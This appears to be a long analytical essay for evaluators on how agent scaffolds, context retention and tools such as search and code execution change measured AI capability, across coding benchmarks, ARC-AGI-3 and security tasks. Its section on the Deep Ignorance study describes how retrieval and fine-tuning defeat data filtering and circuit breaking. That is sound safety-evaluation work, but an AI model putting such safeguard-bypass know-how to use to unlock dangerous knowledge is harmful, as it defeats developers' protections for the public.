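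The fault occurred when Anthropic's servers returned an error code that its software library could not read. At Level 2 it ruined 43 of Opus's 258 runs in the planner-actor-rater loop and 53 in the plan-then-execute loop, but none in ReAct. Counting these runs as failures lowers the two structured loops' scores because of a bug. Leaving them out assumes they would have gone as well as the others, which is generous because the fault occurred after the scaffold had trimmed web addresses from a long record, and longer runs probably involve harder questions. The true gap for Opus therefore probably lies between 14 and 28 points.

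The comparison is also less clear because the ReAct baseline had different tools. It was an unmodified standard version with a web browser instead of the search tool the other two scaffolds had, and it had no text editor.

The two structured scaffolds shared one set of tools, so comparing them is a clean test of loop design. The scores of Sonnet, Opus and GPT-5.5 differed by no more than about 4 points between the two. Gemini scored 11 points higher with the scaffold that writes a plan and then executes it, while Haiku, the smallest of the Claude models, scored 20 points lower, well below its own ReAct score. A loop that makes everything depend on one early plan can lower scores substantially if the model plans badly or can't follow the plan.

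Averaged over the five models at Level 2, a ReAct run made 22 tool calls, against about 9 with a planner, actor and rater and about 6 with a plan followed by execution. When a tool returned an error during the run, ReAct still reached a correct answer 38% of the time, compared with 57% and 51% for the structured loops. This is consistent with the rater and the plan helping runs recover from errors, but a browser and a search tool fail in different ways, and Starace did not test any mechanism. The prediction that planning in advance would help most on questions with attached documents failed, because the only result supporting it disappeared once the faulty runs were excluded.

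The experiment has other weaknesses, including that Starace worked alone. The answers to these GAIA questions are public, so a model may have seen some of them in training. Starace also ran every model with its reasoning mode off to save money. A model that reasons at length before it acts already makes something like a plan, so a separate planner would probably add less. Evaluators who leave reasoning on may therefore underestimate a model's score by less than 14 to 28 points.

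### Comparisons between well-built scaffolds

Scores differ much less when both scaffolds have been carefully developed. In February 2026 METR compared its own scaffolds with those that Anthropic and OpenAI had tuned for their own models. It ran Claude Opus 4.5 in ReAct and in Claude Code, and OpenAI's GPT-5 in Triframe and in Codex, a simple loop with elaborate prompts and a better file editor. It estimated the time horizon for each combination and checked the differences by bootstrapping, which means recalculating them on many random samples of the results. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, or about half. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, which somewhat favours Triframe but is not a statistically significant difference.

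METR quadrupled Claude Code's budget from 8 million to 32 million tokens in case it needed more, but the estimate barely changed. METR also reread runs in which the companies' scaffolds had done much worse than its own, and rescored correct answers that the scoring code had rejected because of stray spaces or line breaks.

METR wasn't surprised by the result, since people mostly use Claude Code and Codex interactively, while its tests run with no human present. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering to do more if the user wanted, although there was no user. The wrappers that connected these products to the test were also rough, and a version of GPT-5 that OpenAI had specialised for Codex might have done better. The comparison covers only two models, both since superseded, but it is still good evidence that an evaluator with a competent general scaffold wasn't missing a large gain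 that the commercial scaffolds already offered.

*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* also found differences of 0 to 8 points in pass rate between scaffolds on Terminal-Bench Pro, Alibaba's set of 400 problems that a model solves by running commands in a real terminal. The study ran three scaffolds once with each of two models on 50 tasks, so an 8-point gap is four tasks. The OpenCode scaffold used 40 times as many tokens per solved task as the Goose scaffold. The two took a similar number of turns, so most of the extra tokens came from the amount of text OpenCode sent on each turn.

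None of these studies shows how much a score would have changed if the same scaffold had been run again. *What Does a Harness Buy?* measured this by running seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and the tiny mini-SWE-agent on repair tasks from SWE-bench Verified, and repeating many runs with nothing changed. On the 45 hardest tasks, switching scaffolds changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, and so did repeating a run. On the larger set of easier tasks, average scores across four models differed by 0.2 points between Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent. Claude Opus 5.5, a model from September 2026, solved 36 or 37 of the 45 hardest tasks in Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode.

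*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) estimated that, across 642 repair tasks, the choice of task explained 32% of the variance in whether a run succeeded, the model 2.7% and the scaffold 0.3%. The model's share is small even though everyone agrees that models differ, so these percentages shouldn't be read as measures of importance. Their ratio is more useful, and the model explained about nine times as much variance as the scaffold. The scaffold did matter for one model, Inkling, which scored 5.8 to 7.5 points lower in one scaffold than in the other two.

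### Where the large gaps come from

Two benchmarks built to compare scaffolds became known for much larger differences. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (Zheng, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested general-purpose agents on 350 real software repairs. According to *Doc2Harness* (2026), the choice of scaffold moved scores on an early version of the benchmark by 27.4 points, while the choice of model moved them by 29.4. The early version of Harness-Bench, a set of office and software tasks, had a spread of 23.8 points across six scaffolds. Both benchmarks now have revised results, which make it easier to see what caused the spreads.

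The largest gap in *Claw-SWE-Bench*, 52 points, came from how the model had to submit its repairs, not from the design of the agent loop. Zheng and colleagues ran one agent, OpenClaw, with one model, GLM 5.1, through two adapters, the code that connects an agent to a benchmark. The bare adapter put the agent in the test environment and sent it the task. The model then had to write its repair as a patch, a text file in a strict format with line numbers and surrounding code. Of these patches, 69.1% could not be applied to the program, and the agent solved 19.3% of the tasks. With the full adapter, the model edited the files directly and the test software generated the patch, which raised the score to 71.2%. METR's guidelines would class the failures caused by the patch format as spurious.

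The main comparison tested seven scaffolds through the full adapter with three models, running each combination three times. The best scaffold beat the worst by 24.3 points with Qwen 3.6-flash and by about 10 points with each of the other two models. The worst was always GenericAgent, which its developers designed to save tokens. With the Qwen model, the whole benchmark cost $39 to run on GenericAgent and $104 on the best scaffold. Without GenericAgent and a variant that software evolved from it, the gaps shrink to 10.3 points for the Qwen model and to 4.4 and 5.6 points for the others.

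*Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compares seven widely used scaffolds on 300 tasks with ten models. It has no bare-bones baseline, so each gap is the difference between a model's scores in its best and worst scaffolds. On the 274 text-only tasks, nine of the models have gaps between 5.0 and 9.5 points. The tenth, Qwen3.8-27B, scored 65.1 in OpenCode and 25.9 in Goose, a gap of 39.2 points.

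The records of the Qwen runs show that one cause was the model calling tools that Goose does not have. Goose gives a model a shell and an image reader but no tool for reading text files. In 261 runs that Yao and colleagues inspected, the Qwen model made 69 calls to missing tools, all but one of them attempts to read a file. Other models used the shell instead. Correcting the call was not always enough, because in some runs the model then worked out what to do but never wrote a plan or produced the required files.

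For the other nine models, chance could explain part of the gap between the best and worst scaffolds. *What Does a Harness Buy?* cites an experiment in which ten runs of the same set-up on SWE-bench Verified differed by up to 6 points. Yao and colleagues ran each combination of model and scaffold once, so the best of the seven scaffolds would beat the worst by a few points even if all were equally good. Some of the difference is real, though, because one scaffold, Nanobot, came last with six of the nine models. Without Nanobot, the gap for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol falls from 6.6 to 3.3 points.

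Another test in *Harness-Bench* roughly measures how much a careful team could gain by choosing a scaffold for each model. Yao and colleagues used some of the tasks to pick the best scaffold for each model, then tested those choices on the rest. Compared with using a single scaffold for all models, this changed the average score by no more than 0.14 points but raised the share of tasks completed in every detail by about 2.6 points.

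The studies therefore conflict mostly because their baselines differ. Gains are large when the lower-scoring set-up loses work between the model and the computer, and small when both set-ups avoid this. The size of a scaffold matters much less, since mini-SWE-agent scores about as well as Claude Code. Other large gaps fit this pattern. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other scaffolds, and the deficit was associated with answers that hit the output limit, which OpenCode did not let the model continue. In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis (2026) raised the number of solved tasks from 43 to 72 out of 169 by shortening old tool results and responding to stalled work, but only when the model had a very small context window. With a large window, the two versions of the scaffold solved similar numbers of tasks.

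Evaluators can find faults like these before a release by looking for signs such as patches that do not apply, calls to missing tools and answers that break off in the middle. Once these faults are fixed, switching to another general-purpose loop will probably add only a few points to the score, at least on software tasks, where nearly all the careful comparisons have been made.

### Do better-trained models leave less for scaffolds to add?

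In theory, scaffold gains should shrink because AI companies now train models on large numbers of agent tasks by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour led to success. This training should teach a model to plan, check its results and recover from errors, which a planner or rater in the scaffold would otherwise do. If so, training has already drawn out most of the easily reached capability, and the elicitation gap has stayed level or narrowed since GPT-4. METR's 2024 experiment fits this account, since OpenAI's further training of GPT-4 improved performance about three times as much as METR's work on the scaffold.

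The argument applies best to tasks and budgets like those in training. A company can't easily reward success on messy work whose results are hard to check, so models may have more unused capability there. An evaluator could put a rough upper bound on that capability by assuming that, with better elicitation, a model would do as well on messy work as on the tasks it trained on. Matching messy tasks to training tasks is hard, but a cautious guess may be enough for a safety decision. Using far more tokens than the model had in training is another way to get more out of it, and is consistent with the argument.

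*Harness-Bench* offers some support. Models with higher average scores varied less between scaffolds, with a rank correlation of −0.76 between average score and variation, or −0.67 without the Qwen model. But this holds only for average scores, which give partial credit. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest average and one of the smaller variations, yet the share of tasks it completed in every detail still differed by 9 percentage points between scaffolds. The choice of scaffold would therefore still matter a good deal to someone who needs finished work.

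On GAIA's harder questions, the strongest Claude model gained the most from the structured loops, contrary to Starace's prediction that the strongest models would be the least sensitive to scaffolds. Without the faulty runs, the gaps at Level 2 were 26 points for Haiku, 22 for Sonnet and 28 for Opus. The gaps at Level 1 did fit the prediction, at 25, 13 and 3 points. A formal test confirmed that scaffold effects differ between models.

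The shrinking gap at Level 1 may reflect easy questions. Opus solved 83% of them with plain ReAct, and no combination of model and scaffold solved more than 85%, so there was little left to gain. At Level 2, Opus solved 56% with ReAct and had room to improve. Scaffolds will look unimportant on any benchmark that a new model has nearly mastered, and the gap may return on harder tasks. But the doubts about the ReAct baseline also apply to Level 2, so the GAIA study is stronger evidence against a general rule that gains shrink than it is evidence that they grow.

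Stronger evidence against the rule comes from newer models. Li and colleagues ran Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, both released in the summer of 2026, on 63 hard command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 4. Claude solved 57.1% in the OpenHands scaffold and 30.2% in a leaner one called PI, while GPT-6 Astra scored higher in PI, with 60.3% against 49.2% in OpenHands. With so few tasks and one scored run of each, the margin of error on each difference is roughly plus or minus 17 points. GPT-6 Astra's 11-point difference could be chance, but Claude's 27-point difference is too large for that.

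Part of the explanation seems to be how each model handles commands that never finish. PI sets no time limit on a command unless the model asks for one, which GPT-6 Astra did for most of its commands. Across all the models, 34 runs in PI got stuck on a final command that never returned, so the model had nothing to respond to. Li and colleagues do not say how much of Claude's deficit this explains. But this difference between models shows how training can make a scaffold feature unnecessary for one model while another still depends on it.

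Training can also make a model's performance depend on the scaffold it was trained in. *What Does a Harness Buy?* cites an experiment by Thangarajah and colleagues in which models fine-tuned on one scaffold's records lost as much as 29 points when moved to another, while models without that fine-tuning varied far less. A developer that trains a model in its own scaffold may therefore find that scores change little in similar scaffolds but a lot in others. This is less worrying for a release evaluation if the developer's scaffold suits the model best, but it may not. On Li and colleagues' three benchmarks, Claude scored highest in Claude Code on two and 8 points below its best on the third. GPT-6 Astra never scored highest in Codex, though it was at most 5 points below its best.

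Better training has probably reduced how much a change of loop can add on familiar coding tasks, but evaluators still can't safely ignore the choice of scaffold. Starace recommends running at least one alternative scaffold to see whether a score depends heavily on the first. This takes little extra testing and can catch a gap like Claude's 27 points, but it can't reliably detect small ones. *What Does a Harness Buy?* estimates that a test with 45 tasks detects a 12-point difference only about half the time, and that detecting a 5-point difference four times in five takes about 445 tasks.

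## How keeping more context raised ARC-AGI-3 scores

Scores vary far more between scaffolds on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games, than on coding tasks, where well-built scaffolds mostly score within a few points of one another. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in one scaffold and 99.9% in another on the same games. The main difference between the scaffolds was how much of the model's earlier work stayed in its context.

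### The games and the score

The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that builds reasoning tests, released the benchmark in March 2026. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes games on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours. The player can use up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell, but isn't told the rules or the goal. Each game has at least six levels. The first is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what players learned in earlier ones. Of the 135 games, 25 are public. The foundation officially scores new models on a semi-private set, which it has not published.

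The score compares the agent's number of actions with a typical human solver's. If the human needs *h* actions for a level and the agent needs *a*, the agent earns (*h*/*a*)², up to 1.15, or nothing if it doesn't finish the level. The second level counts twice as much as the first, the third three times as much, and so on. A game's score is the weighted average over its levels, but it can't exceed the weighted share of levels the agent finished. The final score is the average over all games.

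In a game with six levels, the weights add up to 21. An agent that finishes the first three levels at human pace earns (1 + 2 + 3)/21, or about 29%. If it needs twice as many actions, it earns a quarter of that, about 7%. Thinking and tool calls don't count as actions. An agent that forgets what it has learned scores lower because it wastes moves and seldom reaches the late levels, which count most.

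### What the Standard harness discards

ARC Prize keeps its own scaffold, the Standard harness, simple so that models from different companies face the same conditions. After each move, it adds the new board and the model's visible reply to the record and discards the model's private reasoning. Its instructions invite the model to include in the reply anything it needs to carry forward. When the record passes 175,000 characters, the scaffold drops the oldest turns. A board takes about 4,000 characters as text, so the record holds roughly 40 boards, and fewer when a move returns a short animation.

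At first, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18% on the semi-private set, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize studied 160 replays and attributed the failures to the models' reasoning. The models noticed what an action did without working out a general rule, mistook the games for familiar ones such as Tetris, and finished levels without understanding why. On a public game called cd82, for example, GPT-5.5 became fixed on the idea that the game involved sand physics.

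That diagnosis was at least incomplete. In *PRO-LONG*, Fox, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5.5 as an ordinary coding agent with files and Python, and it did well on cd82. The failure that ARC Prize had found in the model's reasoning went away, although the weights were the same. Better memory may not be the whole reason, because the coding agent had tools that the Standard harness lacks.

### Three ways to keep what the model has learned

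A reasoning model writes private text before it replies. On move 30, that text might include a note that a certain key rotates a bucket and a plan for the next five moves. If the visible reply is only the name of a key, the Standard harness keeps the key press but loses the plan, and the model has to work the plan out again on move 31. A scaffold that retains reasoning sends the private text back with the next request. Companies usually hide this text from customers, so the scaffold sends either a copy that only the company's servers can read or the ID of the previous response.

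In compaction, when the record approaches the limit, the scaffold prompts the model to summarize the old turns, then replaces them with the summary and continues. The summary takes far less room than the boards it replaces, but it can omit a detail that only later proves important.

The third method keeps the history outside the model's input. PRO-LONG, a scaffold by Fox and colleagues, logs every move in a file, recording the move number, level, score, the agent's plan, the action and the resulting board. Some logs grew to 320,000 lines, far more than a model can read at once, so the model searches the log with text commands or Python, for instance to find every move that changed the score. In one run it wrote a simulator of the game, replayed the logged moves through it, and revised a rule where the predicted boards differed from the real ones.

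Losing history matters less when the model can look up the lost information again. *When the Harness Decides Success* (Lencevicius, 2026) tested models on 200 short episodes in which they needed a fact late in the episode and had to pick it from ten options. OpenAI's gpt-6-luna was right every time with its full history. When the scaffold dropped old turns, the model was still right every time if it could look the fact up again, but only 7.5% of the time if it could not, which is about as often as by guessing. Inviting the model to take notes, as the Standard harness does, raised that to only 28.5%, because its notes contained the fact in about a fifth of the episodes. A small Anthropic model showed the same contrast.

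In the ARC games, the model can always see the current board, but it usually learns a rule from earlier moves. Once those moves are no longer in its context, repeating them to recover the rule uses up actions.

### Two settings and GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) reported a test of the first two methods, retained reasoning and compaction. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8% on the semi-private set in the Standard harness. Turning on both settings raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. The model also wrote a sixth as many output tokens, because it no longer had to work out the game from scratch before every move. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

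OpenAI benefits from higher scores, but both settings are standard in ChatGPT and Codex. Customers were already using the better set-up when the low scores came out. The experiment changed both settings at once, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

Lencevicius tried to separate the effects of summaries, notes and retained reasoning by testing Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash on four public games. The model's average score was 9.2 in the Standard harness. Summarising old turns instead of dropping them raised the average to 63.1, but it fell to 36.3 when the model was no longer invited to take notes. Adding retained reasoning, still without that invitation, raised it to 71.8. These results suggest that summaries and notes together produce most of the gain, and an evaluator can add both to any model without special features from its developer.

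These figures are uncertain, though, because they rest on one counted run per game and configuration, and the games were already known to have a large gap. Two runs of an identical set-up on one game scored 58 and 18. On the same game, the counted score for the summary set-up without the notes invitation is 18. That score comes from a rerun with a larger allowance for summaries, done because an earlier run had stopped when its summaries came back empty. The earlier run scored 71, and counting it instead would lower the share of the gap closed by retained reasoning from 57% to 35%.

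Han, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *VISTA*, improved the scaffold around GPT-5.6 Sol step by step on all 25 public games:

| Change, added to those above it | Score |
|---|---|
| ARC Prize's scaffold with boards as text | 13.3 |
| Boards as images | 47.3 |
| Higher limits on actions and time | 51.7 |
| One continuous conversation with compaction | 65.8 |
| Two files of notes | 70.1 |
| Every past frame stored, with a tool to look at any of them | 94.1 |
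| A tool that reads exact pixel values | 99.0 |

Images may have raised the score by saving space as well as by improving perception. An image takes about 300 tokens and a text board about 4,000, so many more past boards can fit in the model's input. In the finished scaffold, which can retrieve any past board, the choice between images and text made little difference to the score. Storing and retrieving old frames added another 24 points to a scaffold that already had compaction and notes, which suggests that summaries were still losing a good deal of information.

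### GPT-6 Astra at every level of effort

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compared the Standard harness with a second scaffold, the Provider Adapter, which retains reasoning and uses compaction. The scores in this table are percentages on the semi-private set, so nobody could have tuned a scaffold by studying the games. The reasoning effort setting controls how much the model thinks before it replies.

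| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Cost | Provider Adapter | Cost | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7 | $26,098 | 98.6 | $17,332 | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | $37,317 | 98.4 | $18,147 | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8 | $40,705 | 99.9 | $18,817 | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6 | $48,090 | 98.4 | $19,285 | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5 | $38,166 | 98.0 | $21,298 | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2 | $49,791 | 96.7 | $23,457 | 61.5 |

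The well-known scores of 62.7% and 99.9% are for the Standard harness at maximum effort and the Provider Adapter at high effort. At every effort level, the Provider Adapter costs less than the Standard harness and scores 36 to 80 points higher. Even with no reasoning, it scores 34 points higher than the Standard harness at maximum effort.

From low reasoning effort upwards, the gap shrinks as the model thinks more, perhaps because extra thinking lets it reconstruct what the scaffold has discarded. Oddly, Astra did better in the Standard harness with no reasoning than with a little. This may be because a model without private reasoning has to put its working in the visible reply, which the Standard harness keeps.

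Readers easily mix up the two conditions. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. The fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7% on that same harness, which is still a very large jump between two models released within months of each other.

### Six weeks of scaffolds for Claude Opus 5

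ARC Prize tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 on 24 July 2026. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports a score of 30.16% on the semi-private set, then the highest of any model, and notes that the short testing window allowed only one level of reasoning effort. Han and colleagues calculated from ARC Prize's scores for individual games that the model had scored 40.68% on the public games.

Others soon scored much higher. Twelve days after ARC Prize's test, Prime Intellect launched a scaffold in which the model works through a persistent Python session and can look up its whole history on disk. Prime Intellect's *Prime Agent* reports scores of 95.0%, 95.2% and 95.5% in three runs. NVIDIA connected Opus 5 to AVO, an agent it had built to speed up graphics-processor code. AVO has a persistent memory and a supervisor that steps in when the agent gets stuck.

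By early September, Strands Agents had almost reached the maximum score with a simple loop, described in *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3*. Its open-source kit follows PRO-LONG's method. Whenever the queue of moves is empty, the scaffold starts the model afresh. The model searches the log, writes and runs scripts, and saves its next moves in a file. The scaffold checks and plays those moves, then adds the results to the log. The model wrote 734 scripts over the 25 games.

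| Scaffold for Claude Opus 5 | Score (%) | Games |
|---|---|---|
| Standard harness | 30.16 | Semi-private |
| Standard harness | 40.68 | Public |
| Prime Agent | 95.0 to 95.5 | Public |
| VISTA | 100.00 | Public |
| NVIDIA AVO | 100.00 | Public |
| Strands | 99.95 | Public |

Strands Agents compares its 99.95% with 30.16%, but the two scores come from different sets of games. On the public games, the gain is 59 points rather than 70. *Prime Agent* (Karten, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes the same mistake in claiming a rise from 30% to 95.5%, though it acknowledges that the official figures are external and don't isolate the scaffold's effect. The team had run Opus 5 in Claude Code, got a lower score than the official one, and used the official one for comparison. NVIDIA likewise warns that its reasoning setting and whole set-up differ from ARC Prize's, so the difference doesn't measure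 AVO's contribution.

Fox and colleagues ran a much better controlled test, on older models. Their baseline was an ordinary coding agent with the same tools but no log, and both versions could take at most 500 actions per game. Adding the log raised the average public score by 18 percentage points across GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Fable 5. GPT-5.5 went from 24.0% to 41.2%. With a limit of 2,000 actions, Fable 5 scored 94.6% in a single run that cost about $1,500. The 97.4% also quoted for PRO-LONG is based on the better of two attempts at each game.

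As expected, the log added little in games where the current board shows nearly everything that matters. But in m0r0, a maze where the player has to steer two blocks together, GPT-5.5 scored 100% in all five runs with the log and averaged 34.2% without it. The score also depended on how the model could search the log. GPT-5.5 scored 23.1% when it could only read files, 27.2% with text search and 38.3% with Python as well. The log also let the model work with less text in its input. Starting compaction at 64,000 tokens instead of 244,000 did not lower the score.

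A scaffold can still do well without keeping all of its context. The Duck, a winning scaffold in ARC Prize's contest for models that run offline, drops its oldest messages. ARC Prize reports that The Duck's makers credited their progress to image input and better base models, and found that hand-built tools hurt performance.

### Public games, code tools and neutral tests

The public games are open to anyone, so a company may have trained a model on them. Han and colleagues can't rule this out, since the models they used came out after the games did. The foundation has seen signs of similar training on its earlier puzzles, when Gemini 3 used the right code for the colours although the prompt had not mentioned it. Scaffold builders also borrow from one another. Strands follows PRO-LONG, Prime Agent's prompt draws on PRO-LONG's, and NVIDIA took design ideas from VISTA. Several scores near 100%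 are therefore weaker evidence than they would be if the attempts were independent.

Tuning to the public games can't explain the Astra results, because those come from unpublished games and the Provider Adapter contains nothing specific to any game. I can't rule it out for Opus 5, because none of the outside teams in the table has a semi-private score, and the same model in the same scaffold scored 10 points lower on the semi-private games than on the public ones. Given the Astra results, I expect most of the Opus 5 gain to carry over to the semi-private games, but nobody has measured it.

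Another objection is that an agent with Python can build a simulator and search through thousands of move sequences without taking a single action, so its score makes it look very efficient. The human testers had no code interpreter or notepad. ARC Prize therefore treats PRO-LONG scores as the joint performance of a model and its tools. The objection is fair if the question is whether the model learns as efficiently as a person, but it matters much less for a release decision, since people who misuse a model will also have Python. The gains also don't depend on code, because neither the Provider Adapter nor VISTA has the model write programs.

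ARC Prize now publishes scores from two harnesses. The Standard harness compares models through one minimal, provider-neutral interface, while the Provider Adapter measures how well a model performs with the features its developer built for it. Both are legitimate measurements, but a low score in the Standard harness is poor evidence that a model is unable to do something. The Standard harness is also less neutral than it looks, because it puts models trained to keep their plans in private reasoning at a greater disadvantage.

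### From puzzle games to release evaluations

Most of these gains belong to the elicitation gap, because the techniques already existed. OpenAI was using retained reasoning and compaction in its products when ARC Prize scored GPT-5.6 Sol at 7.8%, and PRO-LONG came from a team that had been an early partner in testing the benchmark. A stronger effort at release could have found much of what outsiders found within weeks. ARC Prize had no reason to make that effort because it wanted a fair comparison between models, but a developer that wants to know whether its model is dangerous does.

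The mistake is also hard to see from the transcripts, because a model that has lost its plan looks like one that can't plan. ARC Prize carefully read 160 replays and came away with a list of reasoning failures. Evaluators should check what text the scaffold sends back to the model, and they need tasks long enough for the losses to show. In ARC Prize's published runs of Gemini 3.8 Flash, the model cleared 39 of the 47 first and second levels it reached with the Standard harness, and 47 of 50 with the Provider Adapter. From the fourth level on, it cleared 15 of 26 with the Standard harness and 63 of 75 with the Provider Adapter. Lencevicius cautions that these rates largely show where each run stopped, but a test that ended after two levels would still have missed most of the difference.

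The size of the gain can't be used to estimate gains on dangerous tasks. The Standard harness is a weak baseline by design, and a developer that tests its model with its own products' settings will already see much of the gain in its results. The scoring rule also magnifies differences, since halving the number of actions can quadruple the credit for a level. And the games have fixed rules, a clear end, and wrong moves that waste little more than a few actions, none of which applies to making a biological weapon.

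Keeping more context can have little effect on other tasks. In Prime Agent, Karten and colleagues had three models try to speed up the training of a small language model over several days, and the differences between scaffolds were small compared with the noise. With Opus 5, the Prime Agent scaffold scored within 2 points of Claude Code on seven of nine tests with long texts or long tasks. In many of these tasks the agent can open a file again or rerun an experiment, so losing old turns slows it down but doesn't keep it from finding the answer.

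In much of hacking, too, an agent can recover forgotten information by looking again, for example by scanning a server a second time. But a long intrusion also turns up things the agent can't observe again, such as a password that appears once or the reason an earlier attempt set off an alarm. A scaffold that drops old turns could lower scores on long intrusions as much as it did on the late levels of the games. None of these experiments included a hacking or biology task.

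## What search, code execution and specialist software add

A log of past moves helped GPT-5.5 in the ARC games, and it helped most when the model could search the log and run Python over it. Tools like these raise a score by supplying something that the weights lack or do unreliably. That can be knowledge, exact computation, a check on the model's own work, or the power to change something in another system. A command line can supply all four, so these categories overlap, but each one helps on different tasks. An evaluator who leaves one out will underestimate the model on those tasks.

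### Knowledge missing from the weights

Models learn some facts more reliably than others in training. A model may reproduce a famous theorem word for word but get a rarely mentioned figure wrong, and it has no information about events after its training data ends. A search tool lets the model look up an answer instead of relying on what it learned in training.

Suppose a programmer wants a model to use a function from a software library that came out last month. The model writes a search query with the names of the library and the function. The scaffold sends it to a search engine and adds the resulting titles and short extracts to the model's input. The model then requests the manual page, which the scaffold fetches, trims to length and adds to the input. The model copies the order of the function's arguments from that page. Without the tool, the model would have guessed the order from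 similar libraries.

If a model knows the answers to a share *k* of the questions, and finds and correctly reads the right page for a share *r* of the rest, search raises its score from *k* to roughly *k* + (1 − *k*)*r*. With *k* = 0.3 and *r* = 0.6, the score rises from 30% to 72%. The gain is largest for obscure or recent facts and zero where nobody has written the answer down. In Lencevicius's test of dropped history, *k* was about the score from guessing and *r* was 1, so the lookup tool accounted for nearly the whole score. The formula is optimistic because a model that is confidently wrong may not search, and a misleading page can replace a correct memory.

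The search method can be simple. All eleven coding agents that Barbaste and colleagues studied find code by matching exact strings and file names rather than with vector embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place passages with similar meanings close together. This is probably because a model that gets no useful result can try another search term.

Search can also inflate a benchmark score, because an agent with a browser might find published answers, such as those to the GAIA questions, instead of the evidence for them.

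### Retrieval against data filtering

Some developers remove dangerous material from the training data so that jailbreaks and fine-tuning cannot bring it out. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance*, using fairly harmless biology as a stand-in for knowledge about biological weapons. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, one of them on the whole dataset. The strictest filter removed every document that contained several terms from a list of suspicious terms, about 8% of the main dataset.

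Filtering worked well as long as the models had to rely on memory. The filtered models scored no better than chance on one type of test of the stand-in material, and their other abilities showed no visible loss. They also held up well when fine-tuned on about 300 million tokens of the relevant biology, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards had withstood.

To test what would happen if a search tool supplied the missing material, the team then had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers. Experts were meant to know the answers, while other people were meant to find the questions hard without the abstract and trivial with it. Models saw only the question in the closed-book version, and saw the abstract as well in the open-book version. The filtered models and the unfiltered one all did well on the open-book version, so filtering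 had removed what the models could recall but not their ability to read.

A developer that runs only closed-book tests will therefore overestimate how much protection its filter gives once customers connect a search engine. The size of the overestimate is unclear. The experiment gave the model the right abstract, so the model did not have to find it, and the questions were designed to be easy for anyone who had it. In a real project, a person or an agent would have to combine many documents, resolve conflicts between them and fill in steps that nobody wrote down. A model not trained on the field might do much worse at that than one that was. The models tested were also small, and the team had not trained them to follow instructions or act as agents.

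O'Brien and colleagues argue that anyone who can give a model a search tool can also search without the model, so the model probably adds little. That holds for their own questions, which a layperson could answer from the abstract. It is less convincing for long technical papers, because language models are good at explaining such papers to people who can't follow them.

Adding a second safeguard, circuit breaking, did block retrieval. This is further training that disrupts a model's internal processing of chosen topics. Models with both filtering and circuit breaking resisted answering the biology questions even when given the abstract. But every defence failed when O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned a model first and then gave it the abstract. Anyone who downloads open weights can do both, while customers using a model through an API may only be able to supply the text. The two safeguards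 together therefore protect a closed model better than an open one. O'Brien and colleagues also see a use for filtering in closed models, whose developers could connect a database of the removed knowledge for trusted customers and withhold it from everyone else.

### Exact computation

A language model writes a number piece by piece, and one wrong digit makes the answer wrong. If a task requires the product of 48,271 and 90,653, a model with a code interpreter can write a one-line Python program instead. The scaffold runs the program and adds the output, 4,375,910,963, to the model's input. The interpreter gives the correct result every time.

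The advantage of running code grows with the length of the calculation. A model that gets each step right 98% of the time will get all fifty steps right only about 36% of the time (0.98⁵⁰). If it writes a program for all fifty steps, only the program has to be correct, and the model can test it on a small case first. Code also lets a model work through more data than fits in its input. This helps explain why GPT-5.5 scored 11 points higher in the ARC games with Python added than with text search alone.

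Specialist software does the same for calculations that a short script can't do, such as simulating a structure under load. The model prepares an input file, the scaffold runs the program, and the model reads the result. I expect gains from simple calculators to shrink as models get better at long reasoning, just like the gain from chain-of-thought prompting did. I don't expect the same for specialist programs, because more careful reasoning can't replace a simulation that takes a computer an hour. The model must still know which program fits the problem and notice when the output makes no sense, so the gain also depends on the knowledge in its weights.

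Some scaffolds now use code to call other tools. According to Barbaste and colleagues, Codex runs a model's tool calls as code inside V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. One program can then call several tools and combine their output without the intermediate results taking up space in the model's input.

### A check on the model's own work

The clearest early measurement of how tools affect a dangerous capability came from Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for security flaws in widely used software. In 2024, Meta had published CyberSecEval 2, a set of small programs with deliberate flaws. The model received a program's source code and had to reply with a single input that would trigger the flaw, without writing out any reasoning or running the program. All the models scored poorly, and Meta's researchers concluded that language models in their present state were unlikely to disrupt cyberattack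 or defence.

Glazunov and Brand (2024) gave the same tasks to models in Naptime, a scaffold modelled on the way human researchers work. Its four tools let a model browse the source code, run Python, inspect the program in a debugger and report that it has finished. Typically, the model uses the debugger to run the program on a certain input, stop at a certain line and read the value of a variable. If the value differs from the one the model predicted, the model has found an error in its reasoning and can correct it before submitting. When the model reports success, the scaffold checks the result automatically, usually by seeing whether the program crashed.

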